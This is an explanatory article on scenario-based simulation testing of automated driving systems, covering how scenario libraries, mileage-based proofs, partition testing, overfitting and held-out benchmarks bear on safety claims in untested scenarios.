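# Scenario-based simulation validation and safety in untested scenarios

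## What is scenario-based simulation validation, and why is it used?

Scenario-based simulation validation is a method of assessing the safety of automated vehicles. Engineers describe a finite set of traffic situations, run the vehicle's driving software through them in a simulator, and record how it performs. They then use the results as evidence about how the vehicle will behave on real roads, including in situations they did not simulate. The method spread because events such as fatal crashes are so rare that collecting enough data on them by driving test cars seemed far too slow.

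The object under test is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without human supervision under stated conditions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design. Cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and satellite positioning supply data about the surroundings. Software modules locate the car on a detailed map, detect other road users, predict their paths and plan a short trajectory. A control module then converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands.

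A broken part anywhere along this chain can cause a crash, but a crash can also happen when nothing is broken, for instance if the planner brakes too late when another car pulls in close ahead. Engineers call the absence of such shortfalls "safety of the intended functionality". *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) places scenario-based assessment under that heading.

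### From the design domain to a verdict

A test campaign starts from the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the developer intends the ADS to work. A motorway system might have an ODD of dual carriageways at speeds up to 130 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The ODD limits the safety claim as well as the tests, so the developer of this system would not claim that it is safe in snow.

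Engineers then divide what can happen inside the ODD into scenarios. A scenario describes how a situation develops over a sequence of scenes, each of which is a snapshot of the road, the objects and people on it, and the relations among them. Scenarios have no agreed length, though Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical one at around 10 seconds. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list four levels of abstraction at which engineers describe scenarios. A motorway cut-in, where another car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the ADS, illustrates all four.

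| Level | What it contains | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | "A car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the ADS" |
| Abstract | The same description in a machine-readable form | Road: motorway, two or more lanes. Actor 1: changes lane to a position ahead of the ADS |
| Logical | Parameters, each with a range | Initial gap 5 to 60 m; relative speed −15 to +5 m/s; lane-change duration 2 to 8 s |
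| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Initial gap 20 m; relative speed −5 m/s; lane-change duration 4 s |

The numbers are illustrative. Relative speed here means the other car's speed minus the ADS's speed, so a negative value means the ADS is catching up.

Most of the practical work happens at the last two levels. A scenario type, which the literature calls a logical scenario, is a kind of traffic situation whose parameters have ranges but no fixed values. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it. The scenario library is the finite set of scenario types and concrete scenarios that a developer uses for testing.

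A little mechanics shows why the values matter so much. Suppose the other car holds a steady speed, the ADS closes on it at v metres per second from an initial gap of g metres, and t seconds pass between the start of the lane change and the moment the ADS begins to brake. The ADS uses up v × t metres of the gap before braking. To avoid contact in the distance that remains, it needs a steady deceleration of at least

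v² / (2 × (g − v × t)).

With a gap of 20 metres, a closing speed of 5 m/s and a delay of one second, the required deceleration is about 0.8 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. Doubling the closing speed raises it to 5 m/s², which is hard braking. If the gap is also only 15 metres, it rises to 10 m/s², at or past the limit of an ordinary car on dry asphalt. The lane-change duration affects the result mostly through the delay, because it changes how soon the sideways movement is clear enough to brake for.

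At the other end of the range, the other car is far ahead and faster, so the gap only grows and the scenario is trivial. Riedmaier and colleagues give such cut-ins as their example of scenarios that testers can drop, along with long stretches of uneventful motorway driving. Dropping these two accounts for much of the method's reduction in testing.

Three parameters describe very little of a real cut-in. A common scheme describes a scenario in five layers: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. If engineers try ten values for each of the three cut-in parameters, they have 1,000 concrete scenarios. If they add seven more parameters (such as curvature, slope, rain, glare and a car close behind) at ten values each, they have ten billion for this one scenario type. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat exhaustive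 testing of an ODD as infeasible, and for every campaign, engineers have to choose which concrete scenarios to run.

Engineers make the choice in two main ways. They can pick a set they hope is representative, for example by sampling the ranges or taking values from recorded traffic. Or they can search for failures, using an algorithm that adjusts the gap and the speeds from run to run to bring the cars as close together as possible. Many of the 32 works that Zhong and colleagues collected search for failures, using evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning.

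The simulator then runs the scenario. It computes the scene and sends artificial sensor data to the ADS, which returns steering and braking commands. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and repeats the cycle. Engineers can run the software alone or connect it to some of the vehicle's physical hardware. Zhong and colleagues point out that replaying a recording of real traffic is a poor substitute because the recording stops being realistic once the ADS departs from the original car's path. The other drivers in the recording still react to the original car's movements.

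Whether a run passes depends on a criterion that the engineers set beforehand. For the cut-in, they might require that the cars never touch and that the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) never falls below, say, 1.5 seconds. Because criteria vary, Zhao and colleagues use "failure" loosely to mean a death, a crash, a near miss or a human taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about. Some testers count only the collisions for which the ADS is to blame. A pass rate is therefore close to meaningless without its criterion, since the same runs can produce quite different pass rates under different criteria.

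Riedmaier and colleagues formally distinguish testing, falsification and formal verification. Let U be the set of all concrete scenarios in the ODD, and Û the finite subset that the engineers actually run. Testing means checking that the vehicle meets its safety requirements in every scenario in Û. Falsification, their term for the search described above, means finding a single scenario in U where the vehicle violates those requirements. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the vehicle meets them in every scenario in U, which nobody can yet do for a whole driving system.

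The part of U outside Û consists of untested values and unlisted types. Untested values are parameter combinations that nobody ran for a scenario type in the library, such as a cut-in at 17 metres when the tests used 15 and 20. An unlisted type is a kind of scenario that can occur in the ODD but has no entry in the library, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer if nobody thought to include it.

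### Why distance driven looked impractical as proof

The alternative to selecting scenarios is to drive, count the crashes and divide by the miles. Zhao and colleagues describe this as random sampling from the operational distribution, meaning the probabilities with which concrete scenarios occur in real use. Its great advantage is that nobody has to guess which situations matter or how often they arise, but it requires a great deal of driving.

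Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much. Their simplest case assumes a perfect test record. Suppose failures of some kind occur at a rate F per mile, and treat each mile as an independent trial. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below F asks for enough miles that a vehicle with rate F would have produced a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

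(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. So the failure-free exposure n needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the target rate F. The rule works for any unit of exposure, whether miles, hours or scenarios.

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the human rate). Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet, then the leading one, had 55 vehicles and had driven roughly 1.3 million miles since 2009, about 0.5% of that distance.

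The 275 million miles is a minimum, which assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement, on the same reasoning, to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, an assessor would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the imaginary fleet. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that an ADS is 20% safer than an average human driver. Riedmaier and colleagues report an estimate of 6.6 billion test kilometres for a motorway system in Germany.

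The mileage requirement is large for deaths because deaths are rare per mile, but it is much smaller for injuries. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also say that a few million miles without failure could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates. The derivation assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles, and Zhao and colleagues note that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the driving software halfway through testing has two shorter test records for two different systems.

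Robotaxi fleets have now driven hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its total through March was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. According to a headline on a Chinese car-news site, 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026), the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the autonomous total above 300 million miles in late October. In China, Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go had passed 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) by 31 October 2026, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). That figure covers automated driving in general and may include kilometres with a safety driver on board.

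Waymo's 271 million miles do not show that the proof is nearly complete, even though the rule requires 275 million. The required miles must be driven without a death, and Waymo's headline category for the worst crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, so the mileage alone does not meet the condition. The human rate of 1.09 also covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles, while Waymo drove its miles in a few urban areas. Fleet crash statistics like these are good evidence of how a particular service has performed in the past.

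Mileage data also arrive late. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release, and their calculation still largely holds for that question. Even at 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 16 months of driving without a death to reach 275 million miles with one frozen version of its software. It can drive at that pace only because it already has a large service on the road, which a newcomer lacks. Waymo itself describes its mileage data as retrospective and judges readiness for the road through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Simulated tests remain one of the few kinds of evidence that a developer can gather in quantity before carrying passengers.

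### How scenarios became the standard unit of testing

Simpler driver-assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, can be validated with a few fixed tests. International standards and United Nations regulations define the tests, and the manufacturer shows that the feature passes them on a track or in simulation. Riedmaier and colleagues give two reasons why this method does not work for an ADS. First, nobody can specify how a self-driving car should behave in every situation. Second, manufacturers could tune the car to a small, published set of tests, and the results might then not reflect how it drives elsewhere.

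By the mid-2010s, the industry had too few fixed tests to prove safety, and proving it through road driving required too many miles. *Driving to safety* suggested supplementing road driving with other methods, including simulators, virtual testing and scenario testing, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

Germany's answer was PEGASUS, a joint project of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that ran from 2016 to 2019 and focused on motorway driving. Its main lasting contributions were vocabulary and procedures. Riedmaier and colleagues credit the project with developing and using the distinction between functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and they adopt its definitions because they were already widely known in the field. This three-part version omits the abstract level in the table above. Once engineers at different firms described a cut-in with the same parameters,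 they could store it in a shared database, exchange it and count it. Common file formats, OpenDRIVE for roads and other static elements and OpenSCENARIO for moving ones, allowed the same description to run in different simulators. Two follow-on German projects, VVM and SET Level, extended the work to city traffic and to the simulation tools themselves, and large research projects in Japan and Singapore also built on scenarios.

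The alternatives to scenario-based validation each had a drawback that made scenarios look attractive. In shadow mode, the ADS runs passively in customers' cars, receiving real sensor data without touching the controls. This is cheap and realistic, but once the ADS would have acted differently from the human driver, nobody knows how other road users would have responded. Staged introduction means starting on a few streets in good weather, with a safety driver, and widening the ODD as evidence accumulates. Riedmaier and colleagues thought in 2020 that this was very promising for driverless vehicles in a selected downtown area, which is roughly how robotaxis did arrive, but unsuitable for approving a car meant to drive everywhere.

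Scenario tests also suit developers' daily work. A team can run the same cut-in on last week's software and on today's, overnight and with no risk to anyone. Zhao and colleagues compare choosing challenging cases from each part of the input space to debugging, which aims to find defects. They compare drawing cases at random in their natural proportions to acceptance testing, which aims to measure how reliable the finished product is. They argue that scenario testing fits more naturally with debugging, but add that it does not always find the defects that matter most, and that it can also measure reliability when combined with information about how often cases occur.

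Developers and researchers have nonetheless wanted it to do both jobs. One example is Wagner's dissertation, *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, which BMW funded and the Technical University of Munich accepted in 2021. Wagner recorded real test drives, reproduced them in simulation to check that the two agreed, and then varied the recorded situations to create more tests, including a batch of 500 variations. The dissertation presents this as proof that scenario-based testing can get the industry out of its "approval trap", the demand for more road testing than anyone can carry out. It shows persuasively that the tools can work together. But 500 more verdicts on single scenarios do not by themselves establish how safe a system is in traffic as a whole, and Riedmaier and colleagues had named that step as one of the key challenges of the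 approach.

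## What is the argument from tested to untested scenarios?

A batch of passed tests supports a claim about traffic as a whole only with the help of further assumptions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, went through the method stage by stage and listed what engineers take for granted at each one. They left the final safety argument to later research. Written out in full, it has six premises:

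1. The library contains every relevant scenario type that can occur in the ODD.
2. Within each type, results at the tested values also hold at the untested values.
3. Engineers can relate the mix of scenarios they tested to the operational distribution.
4. A run in the simulator leads to the same verdict as the real scenario would.
5. The pass criterion captures what matters for safety.
6. The ADS and its surroundings stay as they were during testing.

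The developer concludes that the ADS will be acceptably safe throughout its ODD, including in scenarios that nobody ran.

Engineers fill a scenario library from expert knowledge, recorded data or both. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts cannot consider every combination of circumstances, and that recordings help only if they contain some trace of the relevant phenomenon. Engineers also have to justify each scenario type they leave out to save effort. For example, a developer who drops animal crossings because the motorway has fences has to show that the fences keep animals off the road.

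The premise about untested values assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the outcome. The braking formula for the cut-in behaves this way over most of its range. Perception software may not, because it often relies on machine learning, which can misclassify an input after a minor change. An ADS that detects the other car at 15 and 20 metres could in principle miss it at 17.

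Sampling scenarios in realistic proportions also relies on the assumption that common scenarios matter most to the safety argument. Neurohr and colleagues warn that unlikely parameter combinations may be the critical ones. They also doubt that any single measure can capture every kind of danger. Under a criterion based only on the time to collision with the car ahead, an ADS passes the cut-in even if it brakes so hard that the car behind hits it.

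After testing ends, new kinds of vehicle appear, lawmakers change traffic rules, and human drivers may start to behave differently around automated cars. Neurohr and colleagues therefore consider monitoring and updates unavoidable for as long as the automated cars are in service.

The argument works only if all six premises are true. If an assessor gives each premise a 95% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. If any premise is false, the ADS may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is.

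### Three conclusions from the same results

"The system passed validation" can mean any of three claims, which need different premises. The first is that engineers found and removed defects. The second is that no failure exists anywhere in the region the tests covered. The third is that the failure probability per scenario, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution, is below a stated bound.

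| Premise | Defects found and removed | No failure in the covered region | Failure probability below a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete library | Not needed | Needed only to extend the claim to the whole ODD | Needed, or else a limit on how often unlisted types occur |
| Results hold at untested values | Needed around each repaired defect | Needed at every value | Random sampling within each type can replace it |
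| Mix related to real use | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Correct simulator verdicts | Needed for the failures found | Needed for every pass | Needed for the overall failure rate |
| Sound pass criterion | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Nothing changes | Needed for the repaired software | Needed for the software and the covered scenarios | Needed, including for scenario frequencies |

The claim about defects is the easiest to support, since one failed run is enough to reveal a defect if the simulator is accurate for that run. It is harder to show that the defect has been removed. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines a failure region as a set of failing inputs that one program change eliminates. For an ADS, this is the set of concrete scenarios in which the system fails because of one defect. Suppose the ADS brakes late at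 a gap of 15 metres because its tracking software briefly loses the other car. Engineers adjust the software and the test now passes. They may have removed the whole failure region, or only the part around 15 metres.

Claiming that no failure exists is far more ambitious, because a single counterexample refutes it. Engineers cannot test every value, so they need a reason to believe that no failure occurs between the values they tested.

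A bound on the failure probability tolerates some failures but requires knowledge of frequencies. Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability per scenario as

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ,

where pᵢ is the share of real-world scenarios that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the chance of failure within that type. Imagine that 5% of scenarios are cut-ins and the ADS fails in one in 1,000 of them. Imagine also that one scenario in a million involves a wrong-way driver, and the ADS fails in one in ten of those. The wrong-way failure rate is 100 times higher, yet cut-ins contribute 500 times as much to θ. (This counts all failures equally. A developer who cares about deaths would have to define failure more narrowly, because a head-on collision is usually much worse than a clipped bumper.)

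By the same arithmetic, a long list of repaired defects can be poor evidence of reliability. Frankl and colleagues show that the testing method that finds the most failures may leave the program less reliable than another method would, because the failures it finds would almost never occur in use. Repairing ten defects that each cause a failure once in ten million scenarios lowers θ by one in a million. Repairing one defect that causes a failure once in 10,000 scenarios lowers θ by 100 times as much. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the bugs were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

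### Arguing that the library is complete

A developer who wants to claim anything about the whole ODD has to justify the scenario library. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) propose a way to do this in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*. They treat a scenario concept, a scheme that sorts traffic into scenario types, as either complete or incomplete for a given use, depending on whether it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. Coverage, by contrast, is the extent to which a set of scenarios or parameter values represents a defined space. A library might cover 95% of the parameter combinations it defines for cut-ins but have no entry for wrong-way drivers, and the percentage would not reflect that omission because it is calculated only over the defined combinations.

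The argument can be set out as a goal structure, a type of diagram that safety engineers use for safety cases. The top goal is that the scenario concept is complete. A strategy explains why a group of subgoals would together establish that goal, and each subgoal is divided in the same way until it reaches something that evidence can settle. At each step, the assessor also states a counter-hypothesis and tries to refute it. If the evidence supports the counter-hypothesis, either the strategy is inadequate or the concept is incomplete.

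In their worked example, the top goal divides into six layers: the five from the common scheme for describing scenarios, plus digital information. The layer of moving objects divides further into "base scenarios" and combinations of them. A base scenario is an elementary interaction between the ADS and one other road user, such as following. The counter-hypothesis is that the base scenarios are incompletely defined.

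Glasmacher and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against it. First, they derive the base scenarios from a structured vocabulary of traffic relations, which lets them check for missing combinations. Second, they applied their rules to inD, a dataset of 13,499 recorded trajectories from four urban intersections. They found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second of the recordings belonged to at least one. They required positive definitions for the categories because a catch-all such as "non-vehicle" would absorb unknown objects unnoticed.

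This check could have failed, but it is quite weak. Glasmacher and colleagues say that four intersections are far from a complete ODD. They also assumed a generic system that responds only to the movements of other road users, which excludes every perception problem. Broad categories also make it easier to label every second. When a mattress slides off a trailer, the car behind is still "following", so the label fits but leaves out the mattress, which is the important part of the scenario.

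Completeness also depends on the vehicle. Radar cannot detect colour, so a concept for a radar-only function can omit the colour of objects, while one for a camera system may need it. The goal structure is useful because it makes such assumptions visible and lets critics challenge a specific box. The counter-hypothesis remains just as hard to refute, because recordings can only show that nothing has been missing so far.

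### How much confidence does a clean set of tests give?

Software engineers debated a similar inference decades ago. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each. Scenario-based testing has the same form, with scenario types as the classes and concrete scenarios as the inputs. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) asked how much confidence a tester should have in a program when none of these tests fail.

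One test per class is enough if every class is homogeneous, meaning that its members either all pass or all fail. If a class contains both passes and failures, one pass is weak evidence about the rest. Testers rarely know in advance that a class is homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor show that in the simplest case, having homogeneous classes amounts to a proof that the program is correct, which makes the tests unnecessary.

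They compared partition testing with random testing, which ignores the classes. Suppose 50 scenario types occur equally often, each type gets one test, and all the failures are in one type. If the ADS fails in every concrete scenario of that type, the 50 tests are certain to expose the problem, while 50 scenarios drawn at random expose it with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the ADS fails in only a tenth of that type's scenarios, the chance is 10% with partition testing and 9.5% with random testing, so dividing the scenarios into types barely helps.

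Their confidence figures are more damaging to the argument. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million passes on inputs drawn from the operational distribution. (This is the rule of three, with 4.6 in place of 3 because the confidence is 99% rather than 95%.) One passed test in each of 100 classes shows only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 25. If a driving scenario lasts ten seconds, that allows a failure about every four minutes. Even a rate of one failure per million scenarios would mean a failure about every 2,800 hours of driving.

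Hamlet and Taylor still found partitions valuable when the classes isolate likely failures. They recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before or that a designer feels uneasy about. They also considered partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to show up in use until it is too late. This is close to the strongest argument for scenario libraries. But once engineers have repaired the faults, the tests that exposed them lose most of their value as evidence. Hamlet and Taylor considered a release test assembled from old debugging tests particularly untrustworthy.

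Later work was more favourable to partition testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews a proof that if testers allocate tests to classes in proportion to their size, partition testing is never less likely than random testing to find at least one failure, wherever the failures are. If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ of the n tests, the chance of a clean result is the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ)ⁿⁱ. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so under proportional allocation this product is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance of a clean result from random testing with overall failure rate θ. If a class's size is its share of the operational distribution, and testers also sample from that distribution within each class, a clean result supports a bound on θ at least as strong as the one from the same number of random tests.

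Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, adds that earlier comparisons had treated failure rates as known before testing, which favoured random testing. Partition testing does better once the model includes the tester's uncertainty about those rates.

Zhao and colleagues compare how safe an ADS is after repairs guided by scenario-based testing or by testing in ordinary driving, and find that either method can produce the safer system. If each of 100 scenario types gets 1% of the tests, a defect confined to one-in-a-million encounters with wrong-way drivers gets 10,000 times as many relevant tests as it would in ordinary driving, while a defect confined to cut-ins, which make up 5% of scenarios, gets only a fifth as many as it would in ordinary driving.

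Chen and colleagues also question whether the operational distribution is the ideal. Nobody knows it for a new product, it changes over time, and it differs between users. They cite the view that software should be robust even in rare situations. That is a good reason to test a child running into the road more often than it actually happens, but estimating a failure probability still requires the actual frequencies. None of the replies removes the gap between 100 tests and 4.6 million. Partition testing remains a respectable way to find failures, but Hamlet and Taylor's objection to treating a small set of passed tests as proof of reliability still holds.

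### Fitting the system to the test

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) object to the assumption that an ADS which passes a set of scenarios will probably pass similar ones. They see a danger that the ADS will be overfitted to the tested scenarios, the same problem that made a small set of fixed tests unsuitable. Even if developers take care to avoid overfitting, they consider the arguments for generalisation "weak at best". All three worked at Mobileye, which was promoting its own alternative, a set of formal driving rules that a planner could provably follow. Their criticism of scenario testing takes one paragraph and includes no data, but overfitting is a plausible mechanism.

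An ADS can overfit to the scenario library even if nobody cheats. Engineers run the library, fix the failures and run it again until everything passes. The final pass rate is 100% because they stop at that point. Suppose every simulated car signals before cutting in. An ADS that has come to rely on the signal will pass every scenario, but fail when a real driver forgets to signal. Adding more cut-ins from the same simulator will not expose the problem if those cars all signal too.

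An assessor can check for overfitting by keeping some scenarios away from the developers, as is standard practice with data in machine learning. If the ADS passes 99% of the library but only 93% of a held-out set of similar difficulty, the developers have probably fitted it to the library. If it passes 300 held-out scenarios without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios drawn in the same way. This result supports a claim about untested values much better than a perfect score on scenarios the developers had already seen.

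An assessor can also hold out entire scenario types. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It introduces 17 new classes of scenario, including animals crossing the road, unfamiliar obstacles and roads blocked across every lane. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA scenario and the other a new variation, so a difference in performance points to the variation as the cause.

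On the new scenarios, the success rates of seven driving models that had learned from data fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The rate for one of them, SimLingo, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data, which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios, dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the routes were drivable. When a large wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, all four of the stronger models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including one with lidar, which could measure the wall regardless of what was printed on it.

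These are research models, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. They also say that CARLA benchmarks typically test models on the same scenarios used to train them, which makes overfitting especially likely. A commercial ADS may generalise much better. But the experiment shows that a model can perform well on familiar scenarios and still fail seriously on modest variations of them, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues feared.

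Once engineers learn which held-out scenarios the ADS failed and repair the software accordingly, those scenarios become part of the development set, and the assessor needs new ones. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its scenarios, but its code and data are public, so the rule depends on developers' honesty. An assessor can also hold out types of scenario that the developers never listed, such as those with animals or painted walls, but only if someone has thought of them.

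## Do tests at chosen values say anything about the values between them?

If an ADS passes the motorway cut-in at gaps of 15 and 20 metres, an engineer can infer a pass at 17 metres only if the outcome cannot change abruptly between those two values.

*Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019) describes the parameter ranges of a scenario type as a box with one dimension per parameter, where each concrete scenario is a point. For the three-parameter cut-in, the dimensions are the gap, the relative speed and the lane-change duration. Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so the box contains infinitely many points, but a test campaign includes only a finite number of them.

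The simplest plan is to lay a grid over the box. With ten values per parameter, three parameters need 1,000 runs and twelve need a trillion, which would take about 32 years at 1,000 runs a second. Some parameters also need far more than ten values. In *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, slides from the carmaker Opel, Weber, Frerichs and Eberle give about 8 × 10²³ combinations for the cut-in alone, a figure they credit to Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt.

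Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, set a much lower target. They calculated how many scenarios correspond to the distance required for a purely mileage-based proof, and estimated how many a developer could feasibly simulate. The first number was about ten times the second. As a rough guide to scale, the 6.6 billion test kilometres estimated for a German motorway system would contain about 18 billion ten-second scenarios at 130 km/h.

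Amersbach and Winner thought that other ways of reducing the effort could close the tenfold gap, but they said the field still lacked representative scenario catalogues and good enough sensor models. Their required number stands in for a driving distance, so reaching it would support a claim about how often the ADS fails, but not about what happens at 17 metres.

### When a pass carries over to nearby values

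To reason from tested values to untested ones, an engineer needs more than a pass or a fail. Let the margin m(x) be the smallest distance between the two cars during concrete scenario x, in metres. Now suppose the engineer knows that the margin can change only so fast as the parameters change:

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y),

for every pair of points x and y in the box. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If it holds, a test with margin m(x) rules out a collision at every point closer to x than m(x)/L, because the margin has no room to fall to zero over so short a distance.

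In this hypothetical example, each cut-in parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, L is 20 metres per unit, and the smallest margin in any test is 1 metre. Each test then clears every point within 1/20, or 0.05, of it.

The grid has to be fine enough that no point in the box is farther than that from a test. If neighbouring grid values are h apart, the worst-placed point is the centre of a grid cell, and with d parameters it lies (h/2) × √d from the nearest corner. So the engineer needs

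20 × (h/2) × √d < 1, which gives 1/h > 10 × √d.

For three parameters, 1/h must exceed 17.3. Eighteen intervals are enough, which means 19 values per axis, counting both ends.

| Parameters | Runs at ten values each | Values per axis needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 19 | 6,859 |
| 6 | 1 million | 26 | about 309 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 36 | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

With three parameters, the engineer can run the whole grid in an afternoon and have something close to a proof. With twelve, running the grid needed for the same argument would take about 150 million years at 1,000 runs a second. Each extra parameter adds an axis and lengthens the diagonal of each cell, so every axis needs more values than before.

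An L of 20 metres per unit is probably optimistic too. In the cut-in described at the start, the gap ranges from 5 to 60 metres. If the ADS reacts the same way throughout, each extra metre of initial gap adds a metre at the closest point, so L is at least 55. That alone raises the three-parameter grid to 49 values per axis, or about 118,000 runs.

Engineers can avoid many of these runs by spacing the tests unevenly. A test with a margin of 10 metres clears a radius of 0.5, ten times that of a test with a 1-metre margin, so the easy parts of the box need few tests. This advantage disappears close to a collision, because the cleared radius shrinks towards zero with the margin. No finite number of tests can clear everything up to the edge of a failure region. The box may also contain points where no driver could avoid a collision, for example when a car cuts in two metres ahead while braking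 hard. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) notes that testers then have to do extra work to confirm that the collision was unavoidable.

The harder problem is finding L. Test results can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. If two tests lie 0.05 apart and their margins differ by half a metre, L is at least 10, but it could be larger because the margin could fall sharply and recover between those two points. The upper bound has to come from knowledge of how the vehicle and its software work.

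### Where the outcome can jump

For the mechanics of braking, that knowledge exists. Rearranging the earlier braking formula gives the gap that remains if the ADS closes at speed v from gap g, waits t seconds and brakes with deceleration a:

g − v × t − v² / (2a).

This changes smoothly with every quantity in it, and L is easy to calculate for any given ranges. But an ADS also makes decisions, which can switch at a threshold. At a gap of 17.0 metres, a planner might brake and stay 4 metres clear of the other car. At 17.1 metres, it might calculate that it has room to move left instead, and pass half a metre from a motorcycle. The margin drops by 3.5 metres when the gap grows by 0.1 metres, and it would drop just as far over any millimetre that contained the threshold. In that case no finite L exists, so the calculation above gives no answer at any grid spacing.

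Learned perception can also produce jumps because it is sensitive to minor changes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls this sensitivity brittleness and lists lighting, weather and sensor noise among its triggers. A detector can even find an object in one video frame and miss it in the next, although hardly anything in the scene has moved. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) links the same sensitivity to safety-critical failures and deliberate attacks.

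The earlier cut-in had a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the detector loses the other car for half a second at the wrong moment, the delay grows from 1 second to 1.5, and the required deceleration doubles from 5 to 10 m/s², about the limit on dry asphalt. Tracking software exists partly to bridge short dropouts like this, so many of them will do no harm. But whether one occurs may depend on reflections and shadows that no parameter in the scenario describes.

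In *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of replacing continuous parameters with a set of fixed values. According to *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), their study showed that a grid of such values can miss scenarios more critical than any it contains. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, interpret the result similarly but note that the experiment covered only perception. A downstream planner and tracker might reduce any jumps in the perception output or add their own.

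There is also evidence about braking decisions. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took recorded manoeuvres from German motorways and simulated each one twice. In the first run, the other cars moved as recorded. In the second, they followed a simplified motion described by a few parameters, as in an ordinary scenario test. The simulations tested four driver models, two of which brake only once the time to collision falls below a threshold.

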